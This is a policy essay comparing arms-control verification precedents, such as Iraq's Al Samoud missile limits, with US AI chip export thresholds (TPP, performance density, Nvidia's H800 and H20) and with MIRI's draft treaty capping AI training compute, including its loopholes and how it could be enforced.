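After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council barred Iraq from having ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq could keep shorter-range missiles, and it developed the Al Samoud and then the larger Al Samoud 2. UNMOVIC (2003), the UN inspection commission, reported that Iraq had imported about 380 SA-2 engines for the programme outside the UN's import controls. The SA-2 is an old Soviet air-defence missile, and Iraq had also taken engines from about 180 of its own.

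Iraq declared that several test flights had exceeded the 150-kilometre limit. The longest reached 183 kilometres, 22 percent over the limit, according to the Washington Institute. Because range rises with the square of speed, a missile needs only about 10 percent more speed to fly that much farther. Iraqi officials argued that the test missiles had flown too far because they lacked the full weight of an operational missile. Their explanation was possible in principle, and the Security Council's limit did not specify a payload.

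Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, asked Iraq to stop the test flights and called in outside experts. Aita reports in *Iraqi Missiles Reported to Exceed U.N. Limits* that the experts came from seven countries and met in New York on 11 and 12 February 2003. Two days later, Blix told the Security Council that they had unanimously concluded from Iraq's own data that both declared variants could exceed 150 kilometres (*Report by Hans Blix*). The missile was therefore banned. Because the finding was about what the missile could do, Iraq could not answer it by promising to fly it with a heavier load.

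Inspectors also limited the missiles' width. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, orders from 1994 restricted Iraqi missiles to a diameter of less than 600 millimetres, which the inspectors considered too narrow for a nuclear warhead. Iraq had widened the Al Samoud from 500 to 760 millimetres, close to the 800 that its earlier warhead design required. That warhead weighed about a tonne, more than three times the missile's 300-kilogram payload, so the greater width did not by itself make the Al Samoud 2 a nuclear weapon. But inspectors could establish that the missile was too wide simply by measuring it, without a test flight or a panel of experts.

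A UN spokesman told UN News (2003) that the missile "must now be destroyed", and Blix gave Iraq until 1 March to begin, which it did that day. On one day, an UNMOVIC team supervised the destruction of three missiles, a launcher and five engines (IAEA, 2003). Iraq had destroyed about 70 missiles by 17 March, when the work stopped before it was finished. The inspectors left the next day, and the American-led invasion began on 20 March.

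Hanely (2003), in *UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles*, described the excess range as "a few miles", though the longest flight was about 20 miles over the limit. He also reported that inspectors had found no sign of missiles that could reach Israel. The Al Samoud 2 did violate the limit, but the American case for invading rested mainly on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and Iraq's compliance on the missile did not prevent the war.

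### Who could measure the value

| Limit | What could change the value | Who judged it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar potential, 1972 | How the transmitter runs | The other party | Satellite photographs and recorded signals |
| Interceptor and target speed, 1997 (never in force) | Fuel load and choice of target in tests | The other parties | Observation of test flights |
| MTCR range and payload | Warhead weight, fuel and flight path | The exporting government | The manufacturer's design data |
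| Iraqi missile range, 1991 | Payload and fuel | UN inspectors and outside experts | Iraq's declarations, test data and the missiles themselves |

The 1997 limits on demonstrated speed would have let other countries judge an interceptor without seeing its design, but its owner could have stayed under the limit by testing it below full speed. The range limits for Iraq and in the MTCR applied to capability, which does not depend on how the owner runs its tests. But checking capability means calculating it from the engine, fuel and weight, and only the owner has reliable figures for these unless inspectors can demand them.

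UNMOVIC could demand the figures, examine the missiles and order their destruction because the Security Council had imposed these powers on Iraq after it lost the Gulf War. The superpowers agreed to no such powers in the ABM Treaty, so the Americans had to judge the SA-5 radar from a distance and ask the Soviets what it was doing.

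## Chips designed to American export thresholds

American export rules rate an AI chip by multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers it works with, much as the ABM Treaty rated a radar by multiplying two quantities. Since October 2022, sellers have needed a licence to send chips above certain thresholds to China. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to the 2022 and 2023 rules with chips that fell just below the thresholds.

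These rules are export controls that one country imposes on its own firms, not a treaty between rivals. China did not agree to them and has no duties under them. The American government can change a threshold without anyone's consent, and it can demand technical data from a company that wants a licence. Nvidia's motive is commercial, whereas the navies and missile forces in the earlier cases wanted a military advantage over the other parties.

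### The MTOPS limits of the 1990s

The United States had limited computer exports by speed before, which it measured in the 1990s in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996, exporters needed a licence to sell computers above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there.

In *H200*, an essay against chip controls, the American technology policy analyst Lewis gives two reasons why these limits failed. Buyers could combine several uncontrolled chips to do the work of a controlled one. Chips also improved so steadily that the government had to keep raising the threshold. In 1999 Apple made a television commercial that showed tanks surrounding its new desktop computer, because the machine was fast enough to fall under the export rules. By 2002 the limit for countries such as China was 190,000 MTOPS,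 about 27 times the civilian limit in 1996. The government stopped using MTOPS in 2006.

Lewis expects the current controls to fail in the same way and to strengthen China's own chip industry. The comparison is weaker on supply, because in the 1990s many companies made processors near the threshold and sold them in ordinary computers. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the most advanced AI chips depend on a few suppliers in the United States and allied countries. But a buyer can still link many weaker chips together, as in the 1990s, and AI work divides among chips unusually well.

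### Total processing performance and performance density

The current metric is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Shorter numbers are less precise, but a chip can process more of them per second. Nvidia's H200, for example, performs 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by a data-centre contractor, calculates its TPP as follows:

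989.5 × 16 ≈ 15,832

On 8-bit numbers the H200 is twice as fast, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, and the result is the same:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The rating multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes, so a company can't change the rating by quoting the speed for longer or shorter numbers. If the results differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The H200's processor covers about 814 square millimetres:

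15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

Only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

The speed in these formulas is a theoretical maximum, with every part of the chip working at once. Under the 2022 rule, the government used the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure. This made the metric easy to check, because manufacturers have little reason to understate a chip's speed in their advertising. A chip often runs well below its maximum while it waits for data from memory, and TPP does not measure how fast that data arrives.

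### October 2022: the A800 and H800

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on the metric later called TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition mattered because companies train large AI models on thousands of chips, which must constantly share their results.

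Nvidia's A100, then its most widely used AI chip, slightly exceeded both thresholds. Its TPP was 4,992, and it could exchange 600 gigabytes per second over Nvidia's own links and another 64 over the standard connection to the rest of the computer. The bureau probably chose the thresholds with this chip in mind.

The rule restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid it by changing one value. In November 2022 it announced the A800, an A100 with the same processing speed but slower links to other chips. The H800, a similar version of the newer H100, followed in 2023. Its TPP was 15,832, more than three times the threshold, but its links were slow enough to keep it outside the rule.

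CSIS gives the H800's link speed as 300 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that trained its models on H800s, reported 400, compared with 900 for the H100. The slower links made DeepSeek's training somewhat less efficient, and its engineers wrote software to send less data between chips. The company still trained its V3 model, which was close to the best American models of late 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

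CSIS also argues that manufacturers could sell chips with configurable link speeds and let the buyer raise them later. This would resemble the rearming of Mogami. The rule already partly addressed the problem by covering any chip "programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second. When Nvidia announced the A800, it said that nobody could program the chip to exceed the limit.

### October 2023: the H20 and RTX 4090D

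A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the condition on link speed. Any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, including the A800 and H800.

A limit on TPP alone would not have solved the old problem of aggregation. Nvidia could have divided the H800's processor into four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 3,958, and sold them together. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the bureau added performance density to prevent this. Each smaller chip would have a quarter of the H800's processing power on a quarter of the silicon, so its density would still be 19.4.

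The combined thresholds for data-centre chips were as follows. "Notice" means an exporter to China had to inform the bureau and could sell if the bureau did not object within 25 days.

| TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | Licence |
| 1,600 to 4,800 | 5.92 or more | Licence |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice |
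| Anything else | | None |

These numbers left a designer little choice. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needed a density below 3.2 to avoid both requirements, and therefore at least 750 square millimetres of silicon:

2,400 ÷ 3.2 = 750

Manufacturing equipment can print a single piece of silicon of up to about 858 square millimetres. A chip with a TPP above 2,400 needed a density below 1.6, which required more than 1,500 square millimetres. The practical maximum for a chip made from one piece of silicon was therefore a TPP just under 2,400.

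Nvidia's H20 had a TPP of 2,368. Nvidia made it from the same 814-square-millimetre processor as the H100, with a large part disabled. The disabled circuits still counted as area, so Nvidia could lower both the TPP and the density without designing a new processor. It also prepared two smaller chips, the L20 and the L2, that fell just below other thresholds in the table, much as navies had built cruisers to the 10,000-ton treaty limit.

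The rule also exempted any chip that its maker did not design or market for data centres if its TPP was below 4,800, whatever its density. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, was over this limit, with a TPP of about 5,285. In December 2023 Nvidia released the RTX 4090D for China, with about 11 percent fewer processing cores and a TPP of 4,707. Its density was about 7.7, so it would have needed a licence if it had been a data-centre chip. The exemption depended on what Nvidia intended the card for, but a buyer could still put it in a server.

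This table shows how closely the chips fitted the thresholds. The link speeds include the standard connection to the computer, because the 2022 rule counted all of a chip's inputs and outputs except those to memory.

| Chip | Metric | Threshold | Value | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 464 | 23 percent |
| H800 | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | 600 | 528 | 12 percent |
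| H20 | TPP | 2,400 | 2,368 | 1.3 percent |
| L20 | Performance density | 3.2 | 3.14 | 2 percent |
| L2 | TPP | 1,600 | 1,544 | 3.5 percent |
| RTX 4090D | TPP | 4,800 | 4,707 | 1.9 percent |

The margins became much smaller after 2023. Nvidia can set a chip's TPP quite precisely by choosing how many cores to disable and how fast to run the rest. Link speed changes in larger steps, because the designer removes whole links. An A800 with one more 50-gigabyte link would still have been lawful, at 514 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia left some of its allowance unused.

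### What the H20 kept

Nvidia gave the H20 about a seventh of the H100's processing power but better memory. It could also restore the full link speed, because the 2023 rule no longer limited that speed.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Link speed between chips (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 900 | 900 |

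Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory, and it often determines how fast a finished AI model can answer. A language model writes its answer in small pieces called tokens. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters, the numbers that the model learned in training. A model with 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. For a single user, bandwidth limits the number of tokens per second to:

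H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48

The H20 is faster here despite its much lower TPP. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two for every parameter. The H20 can perform 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, enough for about 2,100 tokens a second, so its processor spends most of the time waiting for memory.

The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. By the same rough figures, the H20 reaches the limit of its processor at about 37 users. The H100 overtakes it at about 44, and its total output can keep rising until it serves almost 300. The calculation leaves out the record that a model keeps of each conversation, which the chip must also read from memory. Long conversations therefore favour the H20, and its larger memory has room for more of them.

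Training a model, or reading a long document before answering, depends more on processing power, where the H20 was far weaker. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, Tang and Tran (2026) cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. This roughly matches the ratio of the chips' TPP, 6.7. The H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.2 times the H20's.

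The bureau had recognized that memory mattered before it restricted the H20. In December 2024 it banned sales to China of high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that manufacturers package with AI processors. The ban applied only to memory sold separately, so Nvidia could still sell the H20 with 96 gigabytes of the same kind of memory attached.

### The licence requirement of April 2025 and its reversal

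On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This brought back a limit on link speed and added one on memory bandwidth, but the government set them in a letter to a company, using an existing chip as the threshold. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for chips and materials it could no longer use.

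The government reversed its position within months. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences, and in August the company agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China some American chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold few of them that autumn.

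Nothing about the chip had changed between April and August. The government had decided that it preferred the sales to the restriction.

### January 2026: a threshold above the H200

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent fee, according to a legal summary on JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips with a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second still needed a licence for China, but officials would consider each application on its merits instead of normally refusing it.

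The rule names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is about 25 percent below each threshold. The MI325X is much closer to the TPP limit. Introl puts its TPP at 20,800, which is 1 percent below, while AMD's more precise speed of 1,307.4 trillion operations per second gives about 20,918, or 0.4 percent below. AMD launched the chip in 2024, before the rule existed, so it cannot have designed it to this threshold. The bureau evidently drew the line just above existing chips, much as the SALT II negotiators drew theirs around the SS-19.

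The rule's other conditions make it difficult for a company to build a new chip for China with a TPP of 20,999. The rule covers chips that were already on sale in the United States when the bureau published it. For each product, the total TPP exported to China may not exceed half the total that American customers have received. A chip made only for China, like the H20, would have no American sales, so its export limit would be zero. Applicants must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch.

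The bureau now requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test a sample from every shipment of these exports and confirm the TPP, memory bandwidth and other values, instead of relying on a brochure. Tang and Tran note that sending the chips through an American laboratory also lets the government collect its 25 percent. They doubt that the government can enforce the limits on who uses the chips after they reach China.

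The thresholds apply to each chip, and the policy caps sales only as a proportion of American sales. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that China could buy almost a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips that its own factories were expected to make in 2026. The Chinese government also limited purchases, approving imports selectively and in some cases only for companies that also bought Chinese chips. Tang and Tran conclude that the policy eases China's shortage of computing power for now without weakening its effort to replace American chips.

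### November 2026: counting whole data centres

A Chinese company can use a restricted chip without importing it by renting time on one in another country. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters needed a licence to supply these chips to companies headquartered in China, even for delivery outside the country, but those companies could still rent chips in data centres that belonged to someone else.

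The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a large amount of computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12,000,000. That is about 758 H200s:

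12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

This threshold also equals about 5,070 H20s. A buyer therefore can't avoid it by replacing strong chips with a larger number of weak ones, which was possible under the MTOPS limits and the 2022 rule.

Operators could still try to divide computing power among several sites. In February, Tang and Tran reported a warning from their institute's working group that if a customer could split a job among ten clusters, a threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch it. The November rule deals with this by counting "linked data centers" together, meaning those that share resources and balance workloads as a single system. It is less clear what happens if a customer rents from several unrelated operators and connects the sites itself.

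The rule also draws a new boundary based on use by exempting commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which products or videos to show people. These systems can run on the same chips as a language model, so the data centre's operator has to know what its customer is using them for. Data centres that already supply this much computing power have 90 days to obtain a licence.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the bureau also imposed licence requirements on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw a high risk that buyers there would pass chips on. In the same rule, the bureau formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have capped the total TPP that many countries could import but was never enforced. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027,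 so the threshold may still change.

### A threshold tied to China's own chips

Some members of Congress want to take part of this discretion away from the government. In December 2025, a group of senators introduced a bill that would block for 30 months any licences for chips better than those China could already buy. The House of Representatives has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which according to Tang and Tran would extend export-control law to cloud computing.

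In 2025 John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, proposed letting American companies sell China chips that were at most slightly better than the best Chinese companies could mass-produce. This threshold would rise as Chinese chips improved, so it would not go out of date as the MTOPS limits did. It would also let American companies compete for customers who had a Chinese alternative.

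Deciding what China can make is difficult. Published figures commonly put Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese chip of 2025, at about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 12,500. The H200's TPP is about 27 percent higher, and people could disagree about whether that is "slightly" better. American officials would also have to estimate how many chips Huawei produces and how well they work. Huawei might exaggerate both to raise the threshold, although it would then face stronger American competition at home.

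### Lawful products or evasion

The American government encouraged sales below the thresholds from the beginning. In its 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the original controls as focused and said it had tried not to interfere unduly with commercial trade. It had also consulted extensively on the new thresholds with its advisory committees, it said, which include people from the industry. A company that builds a product below a published limit is doing what such a rule encourages. When Nvidia announced the A800, it said the chip met the government's "clear test".

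Critics instead judge the chips by the purpose of the export controls. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI. Selling China the H800, which had all the H100's processing power, did little for that aim. CSIS calls the A800 and H800 "legal circumvention" and quotes Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warning Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around a threshold to enable AI work in China, she would control it "the very next day".

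Nvidia designed the H800 to use a gap in the export rule, which limited processing power only for chips with fast links to other chips. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was acting against chips that fell below the old thresholds but were still useful for training advanced AI. This was a fair reason to change the rule, but it does not make the earlier sales unlawful.

The H20 is closer to a simple case of designing to the limit. The bureau had just rewritten its thresholds after seeing how Nvidia responded to the first ones, and it had set up a notice procedure for chips slightly above the H20's level, so it must have expected products below that level. It seems to have underestimated how useful such a product could be with fast memory, and it had left memory bandwidth out of the formula.

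Nvidia sold both chips openly under their own names, and the government could read their specifications, so neither was a concealed violation. Smugglers who send restricted chips to China do break the rule, and a better metric would not stop them. CSIS mentions reports of single illegal orders worth more than $100 million.

Raimondo's warning also overstated how fast the government would act. The A800 had been on the market for about eleven months when the bureau restricted it. The H20's specifications had already appeared in the press when she gave the warning in December 2023, but the government did not restrict that chip until sixteen months later, under a different president.

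## Testing the precedents against a compute cap

Unlike the American export rules, a treaty with a compute cap would bind China as well, and both governments would first have to accept its definitions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and believe that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, threatens human survival.

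The draft is an illustration and presents its numbers as guesses. It limits training runs, the computations in which a model learns its parameters. It would ban runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also regulates clusters of chips to make these limits enforceable.

### The limit of sixteen H100s

The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 Nvidia H100s. Owners may keep using such a cluster only in a declared facility where inspectors can monitor what the chips do. Smaller clusters can stay where they are without monitoring.

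The drafters put an H100's speed at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and its memory at 80 gigabytes. The limits follow from these figures:

TPP of one H100: 989 × 16 bits = 15,824

TPP of the largest unmonitored cluster: 15,824 × 16 chips = 253,184

Memory of the largest unmonitored cluster: 80 × 16 chips = 1,280 gigabytes

The rounding matters slightly, because at the H100's more precise speed of 989.5, sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,312, 0.05 percent over the limit. An earlier wording of the rule, reproduced in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), rounded the speed up to 990 and set the limit at 253,440, so the same chips were under it. Inspectors would probably ignore the difference, but the rule encourages people to buy exactly this many H100s.

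The drafters chose sixteen partly to fit their limits on training. They assume that an H100 achieves half its maximum speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

16 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

At that rate, a run of 10²² operations takes 7.3 days and one of 10²⁴ takes two years. An unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model in a week, but training a forbidden one would be slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

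### How many H20s fit

Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and 96 gigabytes of memory. If only computing capacity counted, an unmonitored cluster could contain 106 of them:

253,184 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 106.9

Once memory counts too, the maximum is 13:

1,280 ÷ 96 ≈ 13.3

| Cluster | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 253,184 | 1,280 | 53,600 |
| 106 H20s | 251,008 | 10,176 | 424,000 |
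| 13 H20s | 30,784 | 1,248 | 52,000 |
| 9 H200s | 142,488 | 1,269 | 43,200 |

The 106 H20s have the same processing power as the H100s but eight times the memory and bandwidth, which makes them much better at running large models. The 13 H20s have about the same bandwidth as the H100s but only 12 percent of their processing power, so they would need two months for a training run that takes the H100s a week.

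The first version of the draft counted only computing capacity. MIRI added the memory limit after studying distributed training, in which many small sites each train a copy of a model on different data and share the resulting updates. Each site normally needs enough memory for the whole model. Training software commonly uses about 16 bytes per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes are enough for about 80 billion parameters. The 106 H20s could hold 636 billion.

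In MIRI's simulation, the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model this way and requires five times as many sites. The simulation extrapolates from smaller published experiments, so the exact factors are uncertain. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a conference paper on the same problem, also recommends limits on both memory and computing power.

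### What the two metrics leave uncounted

Warship designers exploited the fact that fuel and water did not count toward standard displacement, and a server designer would have similar gaps to exploit. The draft does not limit memory bandwidth or the speed of the links inside a small cluster. It also counts only the memory attached to AI chips. Software can keep part of a model in a server's ordinary memory and fetch it when needed, though this is slower. A company could sell a server just below both limits and compete on the features the draft does not limit.

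For training, the benefit would be modest, because a cluster that already achieves half its rated TPP can at most double its speed at the same rating. Tonnage did not limit a ship's fighting power in this way.

The larger omission is inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares existing rules that use training thresholds and finds that none attaches any obligation to inference. Yet developers can often get better answers from a model by letting it compute for longer. The MIRI draft likewise allows people to keep running existing models. According to the draft, those models did not obviously speed up AI research enough to be dangerous as of August 2025, but models have improved greatly since.

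A small cluster can run a much larger model than it could train. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. It puts the leading openly available models at around 1,000 gigabytes. A model of that size would fit in an unmonitored cluster and leave about 280 gigabytes of memory free.

### Where the rules are more lenient

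Japan began Ryujo as a carrier too small to count toward its national total. The draft treats small clusters much the same way and does not limit how many a country can have. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a RAND model in which a developer hides a run of 5.8 × 10²³ operations by splitting it into 58 runs of 10²², the size at which the draft's monitoring begins.

The drafters forbid owners to split up a covered cluster to escape the rule, link small clusters into one that exceeds the limit, or move chips between sites to defeat monitoring. An owner who did any of these would be secretly breaking the rule rather than using a loophole, and the difficulty would be finding the chips.

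Other lenient categories depend on what the chips are used for. The coalition's technical body could allow training runs above 10²⁴ operations for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses it considers safe. Military and intelligence data centres could have fewer visits from foreign inspectors and more automated monitoring. This leniency may be necessary to get governments to sign, but it would also make a military site the obvious place for a secret project.

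The draft also lets people keep using models already trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and train them further with up to 10²³ operations per run. Developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025. Ansari reports that further training typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation, so even the lower limit leaves considerable room to improve an old model.

### "Effective", "networked" and other open terms

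The draft counts "effective" computing capacity but never defines the word. It bases the figure on the sum of the chips' TPP, which suggests their rated maximum. But since the drafters assume that chips reach only half that speed in training, an owner of 32 H100s could argue that their effective capacity equals that of 16. The 32 chips would still exceed the memory limit, because they have 2,560 gigabytes, but deleting "effective" would be a simpler way to prevent the argument.

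The article that requires monitoring restates the limit as capacity alone, as does an appendix. An owner of 106 H20s could cite those passages against the definition, which also includes memory. The drafters seem to have added memory to the definition and forgotten to add it to the other passages.

The draft defines a networked cluster. Chips count together if they are "physically co-located", if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if their owner has networked them "to perform workloads together". The draft does not specify how close co-located chips must be. Its example is three servers in one building, so it is unclear whether chips in two buildings on one campus would count as co-located.

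The bandwidth figure is also less of a barrier than it looks. Suppose that two sites train a model with 10 billion parameters and exchange one 16-bit number per parameter every 38 minutes, the interval Ansari gives for a distributed run called INTELLECT-1:

10 billion × 16 bits = 160 gigabits

A 1 gigabit per second connection can send this in 160 seconds, about 7 percent of the interval. The two sites would still count as one cluster because they work together, but inspectors would have to prove what the owner was using the connection for. The Americans had a similar problem proving the purpose of the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk.

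The draft also leaves unclear when one training run ends and another begins. A cluster of sixteen H100s could finish a run of just under 10²² operations every week. A hundred such runs, each continuing from the last, would add up to almost 10²⁴ operations in two years. The owner could count these as a hundred lawful runs and an inspector as one forbidden run, because the draft doesn't specify whether to add them together.

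Finally, the drafters leave the definition of "AI chips" to an annex. SALT I's negotiators left "heavy" undefined while the Soviet Union was already developing the SS-19. Negotiators of a compute treaty would also be tempted to sign first and settle the definition later, when companies would already have products to defend.

### What owners could convert later

Japan needed a dockyard to give Mogami larger guns, but an owner with two lawful clusters in different cities could combine them by moving one in a van or connecting them over the internet.

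Large monitored data centres have even greater conversion potential. Under the draft, a site with 100,000 H100s could go on serving users. By the drafters' own assumptions about speed, the same chips could complete a forbidden training run in less than three hours:

10²⁴ ÷ (100,000 × 1,979 trillion × 0.5) ≈ 10,100 seconds

A real run would take longer, because it is hard to use so many chips efficiently on a small job. Even so, occasional inspections would be too slow, so the draft calls for continuous monitoring and requires owners to switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify. It also suggests connecting chips with slow cables, which are adequate for inference but not for training. The slow cables work as a limit only while inspectors are watching, because a technician can replace a cable much faster than a dockyard can replace a turret.

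A government could also convert its chips by leaving the treaty. The draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must give up its covered clusters or make them permanently unusable. The drafters acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. They also mention North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions.

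### Where chips differ from ships and missiles

The Washington Treaty listed the ships to be scrapped by name, but there are far too many AI chips to list individually. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and about 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. If 1 percent of those 3.36 million chips were hidden, they would fill 2,100 clusters of sixteen chips.

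Chips can also be combined in a way that weapons cannot. A developer can train one model on many small clusters, at some loss of efficiency, but a navy could not make a battleship out of two 8,000-ton cruisers.

Improvements in software weaken a fixed compute cap over time. Barnett reports estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lower rate, a run of 10²² operations could achieve after about four years what initially required 10²⁴, and at the higher rate, after less than fourteen months. Treaty cruisers also improved within a fixed tonnage, but much less, gaining a few inches of armour in ten years.

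Chip companies also release new designs every year or two, faster than a navy could build a cruiser. The draft therefore restricts research into better AI chips and more efficient training methods, although no naval treaty restricted research into lighter boilers. Without these limits on research, the drafters expect that the monitoring threshold would have to fall by a factor of three each year, until it reached ordinary consumer computers.

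A country also cannot scrap a model as convincingly as it can a ship. Anyone can copy the model's files, so other governments could not be sure that the owner had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore thinks preventing a dangerous model would be much easier than containing one.

Nvidia has to publish a chip's specifications to sell it, which helps with enforcement, whereas Japan had strong reason to hide Mogami's weight. But a company selling to thousands of buyers also has good reason to design the best product the rules allow, and it can do so again with its next chip.

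Equal limits may not be equal in practice. Tang and Tran report that analysts generally consider the H200 ahead of Huawei's Ascend chips in software and in the networking of large clusters. A Chinese cluster might therefore do less useful work than an American one with the same rated capacity. Britain and the United States had a similar argument over cruisers in 1927.

### Where the comparison holds

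The comparison is strongest for the physical equipment. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that arms-control inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and finds no equivalent for predicting an AI system's harmful behaviour. But inspectors can count chips, check their memory capacity and test their speed, and these measurements are at least as reliable as those of a warship's standard displacement.

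Chips also come from a few factories, as warships came from a few shipyards. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make high-bandwidth memory. This would help a coalition track new chips, though Ansari warns that China's investment in its own factories may end the concentration.

The incentives are similar too. The export rules have already led designers to make chips that fall just below a threshold but have valuable properties the metric missed. A treaty would give designers the same reason to look for such properties, and it would be harder to amend than export rules because a rival would have to agree.

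### Can inspectors enforce the limit?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are among the more hopeful. They cite arms control as evidence that rivals will cooperate against extreme shared dangers, and they describe six largely independent ways to check compliance:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
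- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A full version of any one of these could in principle verify compliance by itself. But many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have not been tested against a determined opponent.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review, reports Baker's similar 2023 argument that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they prepared early and focused on chips.

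The preparations would take time. Ansari rated twenty possible mechanisms and found that those a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. Counting operations inside the chip, for example, would take an estimated 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to deploy widely, whereas physical inspection is already possible.

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could still monitor declared facilities and track new chips if the threshold fell. Finding existing hidden chips would become impractical first. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100s use. A cluster of sixteen H100s would use about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home chargers for electric cars. The MIRI agreement also predicts that finding clusters would become quite difficult somewhere below 100 chips.

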